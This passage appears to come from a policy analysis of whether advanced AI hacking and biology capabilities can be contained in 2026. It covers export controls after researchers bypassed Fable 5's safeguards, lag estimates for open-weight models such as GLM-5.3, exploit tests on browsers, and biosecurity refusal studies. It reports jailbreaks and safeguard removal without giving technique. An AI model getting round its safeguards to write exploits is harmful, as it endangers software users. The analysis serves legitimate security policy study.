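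Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. The order took effect immediately and applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific explanation. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

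The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely relied on a power to inform a company privately that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department had used this power fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. It says that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

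This is the marginal risk argument again. If Anthropic is right, the order did almost nothing to stop that particular misuse, but it took the models away from all their legitimate users, including defenders. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, and the government may have been worried about more than one report. Both products used the same underlying model, so a broader bypass could have given Fable 5's users much of what Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find such a bypass eventually.

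*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

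On 16 June, while both models were offline, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model, with open weights. An American order could not recall the weights once they were public.

### Estimating the time left

In the spring, most estimates of how long defenders had were informed guesses. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave them "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind in general ability. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 May Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that other labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models six to twelve. In June Anthropic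 expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

If anything, the guess about other labs overestimated how far behind they were, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. Amodei also treated the size of the gap as the time remaining, but in early May, a rival six months behind a model announced in early April is only five months from matching it.

In July AISI published a measurement, using 70 short hacking tasks and its simulated networks. The tasks ranged from 18 that a technically minded beginner could solve to 8 that call for more than ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for a closed model with similar results and compared release dates:

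lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, lagged by five months. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these results, and is down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025.

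DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside the range on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true lags may be a little shorter.

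The bigger problem is that AISI's method dates only abilities that open-weight models have already matched. It showed that they had reached the level of February's closed models, but not when they would reach Mythos Preview. Adding four to seven months to April gives a date between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models kept to the old trend, they would need those seven months as well:

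4 to 7 months + 7 months = 11 to 14 months

That would put the date between March and June 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview, was available by late September, so the shorter estimate was much closer.

The difference between four months and seven matters because repairs take a long time. By convention, software developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes the details. If a partner found a flaw 30 days after Mythos Preview's launch and the developer used all 90 days, four months would pass before any users had installed the fix. With seven months, users would have about 90 days to install it.

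Attackers also care about price. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeated attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it lacks a skill the attack needs.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. It combined several sets of tasks using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, so both institutes put the lag at about four months.

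GLM-5.2's lag varied by skill in CAISI's tests. On capture-the-flag tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Mythos Preview 66%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, they scored 21% and 57%. GLM-5.2's score was about 60% of Mythos Preview's on the first test but less than 40% on the second. GLM-5.2's safeguards were also inconsistent. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to work on the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

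Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average.

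But Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, within the usual limit on how much text a model could process. Only four publicly released closed models had completed the attack before.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed, February) | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version (closed, April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July (closed) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
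| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July, weights to follow) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The simulated network has no defenders and was built with a path for the attacker, so a model can succeed with persistence and ordinary hacking skill. Building a working exploit for a modern browser is much harder. In late July, at least once Kimi K3's weights were out, it was too late to contain the ability to take over a poorly defended network, but probably not too late to contain the ability to write a full browser exploit.

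Even the score of zero leaves some doubt. A model with a 5% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in eight, and a real attacker may need only one exploit.

Security companies disagreed about how far the capability had already spread, and sometimes the same person made points on both sides. Drew Dennison co-founded Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code and had access to Mythos through Glasswing. In July he told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". He also said that open-weight models were catching up fast, and that restricting the best models did nothing about the models people had already downloaded.

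Semgrep's own test shows why he could believe both. Semgrep asked models to find one common type of flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see something. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and the best result from Anthropic's coding tool was 37%. GPT-5.5 scored 61% when it ran inside Semgrep's own software, which pointed it to the most likely places to look. Semgrep cautioned that this was a single run on one type of flaw. Still, it suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model, and restrictions on the model do not stop anyone from building such software.

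According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were also discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Jason Baker, a consultant who follows these forums, said many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real use were not very good, and most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, had said the company would probably have an open-weight rival to Fable before the end of the year.

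## GLM-5.3: the dispute over whether containment had ended

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and published the weights at the end of the month. By late September Anthropic was warning that anyone could now download the kind of model it had spent the spring helping defenders prepare for. People disagreed about how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview, how much harm it was doing, and whether there was still any point in restricting models like it, though few disputed that it was powerful and freely available.

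### A two-week delay

According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training rather than a larger model. Axios reported that this training included practice at hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

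Z.ai also tested the model on real code. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's count of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. The model did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

During the two-week delay, selected security partners tested the model while Z.ai worked on its safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, say these safeguards include screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them that such safeguards are harder to enforce once the weights are public.

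Z.ai's two-week delay was a much smaller measure than Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking. Two weeks is also very little time for repairs. Open-source maintainers were patching about three of the flaws Anthropic had reported each day, so they would fix about 40 in that time.

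Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay before its partners finished testing. The test results could help the company improve the safeguards, but it probably never expected the results to stop the release.

### How close the model came to Mythos Preview

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

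Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September and compared the model directly with Mythos Preview on two tests. One was ExploitBench, the set of Chrome exploit tasks that CAISI also uses, and the other was an internal test in which a model has to take control of what a program does next. The table combines results from *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware).

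| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full control of the program, internal test | 4% | 6% |

These percentages are lower than the ExploitBench scores that CAISI reported in July, apparently because those scores gave credit for partial progress.

A difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could be luck, and so could the difference between 4% and 6% on about a hundred tasks. The improvement over earlier models is harder to attribute to luck. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 all scored zero on the internal test. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail a hundred tasks in a row less than 2% of the time, so the earlier models were very probably worse. GLM-5.3 therefore added a lot to what people could already do with open-weight models, which is the relevant comparison for marginal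 risk.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found that the model's safeguards were fairly easy to remove.

Tom's Hardware was rather sceptical of the warning from Anthropic, which sells a competing product and has campaigned for regulation. The site pointed out that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That is an obstacle for an amateur, but less of one for a criminal group that can rent or steal computers. Hosting companies also rent out access to the model cheaply, though they could in principle monitor what their customers do.

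GLM-5.3 did less well in tests of longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. No other open-weight model had done as well in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar assessment. The scenarios were not identical, so the results are only roughly comparable.

Irregular also found reason to doubt some of the model's successes at finding flaws. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in one set of tests on open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. The model may have recognised some of the flaws from its training rather than working them out. An attacker can still use a remembered flaw if the target has not fixed it, but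 a model that depends on memory would be much less useful against new code.

GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by the autumn the best closed models were well ahead of both.

### Four months behind, or six to seven

Epoch AI estimated a longer lag than CAISI did. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

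Much of the disagreement may come from the two institutes counting back from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Epoch AI's result on 23 October as a match with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that date gives late March to late April, a period that includes Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April. CAISI seems to count back from the open-weight model's release, as it did for GLM-5.2. Four months before 14 August is mid-April, so both institutes may have matched GLM-5.3 to closed models released at about the same time.

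| Time from Mythos Preview's launch to | Months |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's launch, 14 August | 4.2 |
| Publication of its weights, end of August | about 4.7 |
| Epoch AI's summary, 23 October | 6.5 |

The lag measured up to today is how far behind open-weight models are now, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. Measuring only up to a model's release gives the time its developer took to catch up.

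If Barry counted back from August instead, GLM-5.3 would match closed models from January or February, and the two institutes would really disagree. The most likely explanation would then be their choice of tasks. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index concern building exploits, but GLM-5.3 was stronger at finding flaws, so an index with more tests of finding flaws would probably give a shorter lag. Readers could also confuse the hacking estimates with Epoch AI's figure for general ability, an average lag of four months since January.

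The time until the weights came out matters most to defenders. In the earlier example of a flaw found 30 days after Mythos Preview's launch and fixed 90 days later, users would have had only about three weeks to install the fix before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### Attacks on Firefox and Chrome

In September and October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that millions of people were using. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla's Firefox browser is open-source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it to the public code. The fix shows where the flaw is while people are still using the version that has it.

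The researchers set up an offline copy of the environment and gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each new version of Firefox, using only information public on the day of that version's release. The model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

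The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including the test environment and early trials, so the first attack was far more expensive than the sixth. A criminal group could probably spend less because it wouldn't have to run a careful experiment, but it would still need to do some of that work. After that, it could attack each new version for about $1,000.

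GLM-5.3 probably did not produce this result from memory. Mozilla released all six versions after the model's weights came out, so the model could not have learned about these fixes in training.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. They warn that these failures are not strong evidence of safety, since better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of one candidate for such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

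Anthropic had reported that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash exploited Chrome in eight hours for $20.40. That model started with two known flaws, at least one of them recently made public. Epoch AI was trying to break into current versions of Chrome, which is much harder, so the two results are compatible.

In July it was probably still possible to keep the ability to write a full browser exploit out of open-weight models. By October it was too late for Firefox exploits, at least when the model could start from a published fix, but perhaps not for Chrome exploits. A general verdict on "AI hacking" would hide this difference between the two browsers.

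Firefox and Chrome now issue weekly updates. If an attack takes up to two days to build and the next version contains the fix, the attacker has at least five days to use the attack, and longer against people who are slow to update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to ordinary users. Both measures are mitigation and would also help against closed models. Keeping fixes private has a drawback for open-source projects, whose outside contributors normally expect to see changes as they happen.

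### Black October

While Epoch AI was finishing its experiment, a series of serious flaws and break-ins led security workers to call the month "Black October". The worst flaws were in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that two teams found a pair of critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. Security researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work.

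PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update on 20 October and released it the next day. But details of the attack had leaked before the update was ready, and the first fixes did not cover older versions of PHP. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that the NSA told website owners to install the update at once or go offline until they could. Many sites went offline, including some government sites.

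Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that thousands of users had tried to exploit the flaws as early as ten hours before the official announcement, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Cloudflare later detected millions of attempts on its network, though far fewer may have succeeded.

Several other flaws became public the same week. A researcher reported that certificates from the company eMudhra relied on weak keys, which could let hackers impersonate legitimate websites. GitLab, a platform for software developers, fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Anthropic's Claude.

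Reuters reported on 19 October that a criminal had used AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker was using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. At the end of the month, thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, by far the largest theft of its kind. *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) says that many people blamed a North Korean group.

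AI clearly helped people find the PHP flaws, but GLM-5.3 does not seem to have been involved. One team, from the firm Calif, used OpenAI's best models, and the other, from Google's security company Wiz, used models developed in-house. Some of the attacks may have used open-weight models, although the Center for AI Safety does not name the models behind the two automated campaigns. It also mentions unconfirmed speculation that AI was behind an attack on the refrigerators of French supermarkets.

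Noah Smith, a commentator whom Wilson quotes, blames open-weight models, saying they have "democratised access to high-quality hacking". The attacks did come within two months of GLM-5.3's release, but that is weak evidence because closed models were also improving quickly. Some of the incidents counted as part of Black October began much earlier. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions one in which attackers had tampered with a backup program's update servers between April and July, before GLM-5.3 existed. Wilson also quotes Adam Meyers, of the security company CrowdStrike, who thinks AI has not invented new types of attack and that its advantage is being able to work fast and keep trying.

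The lack of a proven link is not very reassuring either. When a criminal uses Claude or ChatGPT, the developer can notice and publish a report. Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of its model, so people may not learn that an attack used one until investigators recover the attacker's tools. Public evidence will therefore tend to understate the role of open-weight models in attacks.

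### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people exaggerated the danger from the start. A few weeks before Black October, he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview's ability and that little seemed to have changed in the month after its release.

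Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He says he largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it". He is no longer sure "fine" is the right word for an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain their software. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. He still thinks serious harm requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, an attacker with the Firefox exploit must also get people to visit the malicious page.

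Lambert's evidence from September is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent almost five months on repairs. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attackers could have looked for the flaws that Glasswing's partners found while those flaws were still unfixed. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release was therefore partly a result of the delay. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover break-ins.

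The PHP flaws give Lambert's position some support. PHP runs most of the web, and the flaws remained unfixed for more than seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but nobody is known to have used them in that time. The model may have been unable to find them, nobody with bad intentions may have looked hard enough, or someone may have found them and kept quiet. The third possibility seems least likely, because an attacker with access to that many websites would probably have attracted attention.

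In July, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* had already given a reason to doubt that a model's difficulty with multi-stage attacks offers much protection. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many of its tasks at once. A gang could direct a team of agents to break into a network, stay there and spread further. On this view, a weaker model that nobody can monitor may do more harm than a stronger one that its developer watches. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was still unreliable at long attacks in the autumn, but an attacker with hundreds of possible targets doesn't need a reliable model if each attempt costs little.

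Lambert is arguing about L, the break-even rule's term for the loss that containment averts. Anthropic's claim that Mythos-like models "have now arrived" is about how far the capability has spread.

Both could be right, since a capability can spread widely and still do less damage than people feared. Fasano and colleagues accept that the capability can also help defenders, but they think the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

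### Access for defenders, and testing before release

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, which gave priority to large organisations, even though the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's software also need to find flaws in it.

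Price matters to these defenders as well. In November the testing company Vals compared models on two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Low prices help attackers, but Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, said they also help companies that want to test their own systems.

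Some people who want open-weight models for defence also care who makes them. In a July draft on security policy, ekr (2026) calls it critical that trusted providers develop both hosted and open-weight models. Customers must send their data to somebody else to use a hosted model, while a local model may behave maliciously if an untrusted developer trained it. ekr also writes that AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

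Others want more testing before a release. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The Straits Times that China's AI industry needed stronger checks. Testing could have changed the outcome for GLM-5.3 only if Z.ai had been willing to withhold the weights after a bad result. A developer could commit to this by specifying in advance which result would stop a release, such as a working exploit for a current browser. Z.ai instead set a period that would end regardless of what its partners found.

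### What governments decided

No government appears to have announced by early December that it was giving up on containing advanced hacking abilities. CAISI had measured GLM-5.3's abilities and estimated its lag at four months, but this finding did not commit the US government to any policy. At the end of September President Trump met technology leaders. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that they agreed on no concrete limits, only an "ethically binding" understanding.

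Most official responses to Black October were mitigation. The NSA urged website owners to install the PHP update, and Japan declared a cybersecurity state of emergency after a series of attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that over the next two years hackers would very probably use AI to attack critical infrastructure faster and on a larger scale. China's draft export controls would not affect GLM-5.3, because its weights were already public.

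Efforts to contain newer capabilities continued. OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Cyber model only to selected customers in November, and in early December the NSA reportedly asked American labs to pause their research on breaking encryption. Containing one capability while accepting that another has spread is reasonable. Biosecurity agencies do the same when they protect clean districts after failing to contain a pest in another.

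Australia's pest committee announced when it stopped trying to eradicate the varroa mite, and then paid for a programme to help beekeepers live with it. No comparable body decided when to stop trying to contain GLM-5.3, so nobody was responsible for organising or funding the transition. When the PHP flaws became public, volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý did much of the repair work.

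## AI help with biological weapons: when other barriers remain

A person who downloads a model that is good at hacking can use it against a target the same day. Someone making a biological weapon would still need a laboratory, biological material and the skill to work with it, which the model can't supply. Containment may therefore continue after the information has spread, much as controls on fissile material stayed useful after physicists could design a bomb from public sources.

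The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a published design, can help a user work out why an experiment failed. It may therefore weaken the barriers of both knowledge and practical skill.

### How the judgement moved

In 2025 the leading American developers began taking precautions against biological misuse without having shown that their models were dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes their reasons. Anthropic strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use biological weapons. OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind thought a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level within months.

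The same doubt is a stronger reason for caution with open-weight models, because released weights cannot be recalled. But it already applied to models that anyone could download. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, and could not rule out that most belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk. That zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but developers cannot control how a model is deployed once its weights are published.

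According to the summary in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the companies' own assessments changed fairly little over the following year. Anthropic thought that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known types of biological weapon, but fell short of the threshold for helping experts with new ones. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at its High level. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert threshold.

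Open-weight models changed more. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 dual-use biology tasks, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, and the model refused none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology. In its own tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted against it.

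A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Marshall works, had 15 specialists write 542 prompts, including 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and tested 52 models on them. The most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

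Even these refusal rates probably overstate the protection in open-weight models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions with their safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can still repair those safeguards.

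It is therefore too late to contain whatever biological information GLM-5.2 can provide. Refusal tests cannot show how much that matters, because they measure which requests a model refuses, not what people can do in a laboratory with the answers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Before 2026, published studies of AI help with hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

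Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff assessing the work did not know which participants had used AI.

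The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' planning assumption for this | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
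| Grew cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. It seems to have helped with growing cells, which the AI group also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

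The main result is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The trial is better evidence against the large gains people expected beforehand.

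Participants' opinions also suggest that the help was modest. Those with AI came to see it as less useful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Laboratory work relies heavily on judgement by eye and hand, which a video may convey better than text. The models also often gave wrong answers when participants were choosing materials for assembling DNA.

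Nine participants, about one in 17, finished the central tasks with no teaching and almost no experience. The skill barrier therefore stops most novices but not all, at least when somebody else provides the laboratory. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work and did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project, so a novice working alone would probably do much worse.

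Other limitations could make the trial understate the help available now. The newest model available to participants was from August 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so anyone can now download a model that is probably better than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues add that newer tools made for biology produce fewer of the errors that hindered participants, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions.

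Trials like this are too slow to guide decisions about individual releases. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. SecureBio puts the open-weight lag at around four months, so open-weight developers could already have caught up with the models in the trial by then.

### Screening, materials and detection

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious requests. This protection works whether the customer got their information from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

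Better screening of DNA orders could compensate for the spread of knowledge. Suppose AI doubles the number of people who could misuse a dangerous piece of DNA if they had it, and screening misses 10% of their orders. Reducing the misses to 5% would bring the number of successful orders back to its earlier level. But this works only if nearly every supplier screens, because a buyer can avoid the check by finding one that doesn't. Persuading the last few suppliers to screen may therefore help more than improving the test at the others.

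AI could also weaken DNA screening. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists evasion of this screening among the abilities that Anthropic tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marshall and colleagues say models should refuse to give any ordinary user a small category of information, which includes detailed advice on evasion and information on how to obtain live, high-risk pathogens. US authorities regulate some of these pathogens as "select agents". Someone who controls the physical barriers therefore still has reason to care what models will explain.

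Disease detection is mitigation, since it helps only after somebody has fallen ill, but it can make an outbreak much easier to contain. If cases double every three days, health workers who notice an outbreak two weeks earlier have about one twenty-fifth as many cases to isolate and trace. The same surveillance finds natural outbreaks, so it would be useful even if AI gave attackers no help.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

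A model trained to refuse dangerous questions usually still has the knowledge to answer them, so removing the refusals is enough to recover it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering a model's training text could prevent the model from learning that knowledge.

The researchers trained several versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list based on biology papers relevant to misuse, and let more than 90% of documents through. In the strictest version, they discarded everything the filter flagged. In another, a second program reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

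To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered one, and scored at about chance when they could not compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

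The filtered models were also much harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing biology with about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as earlier safeguards could. One earlier safeguard, which suppresses dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a user could undo it by accident.

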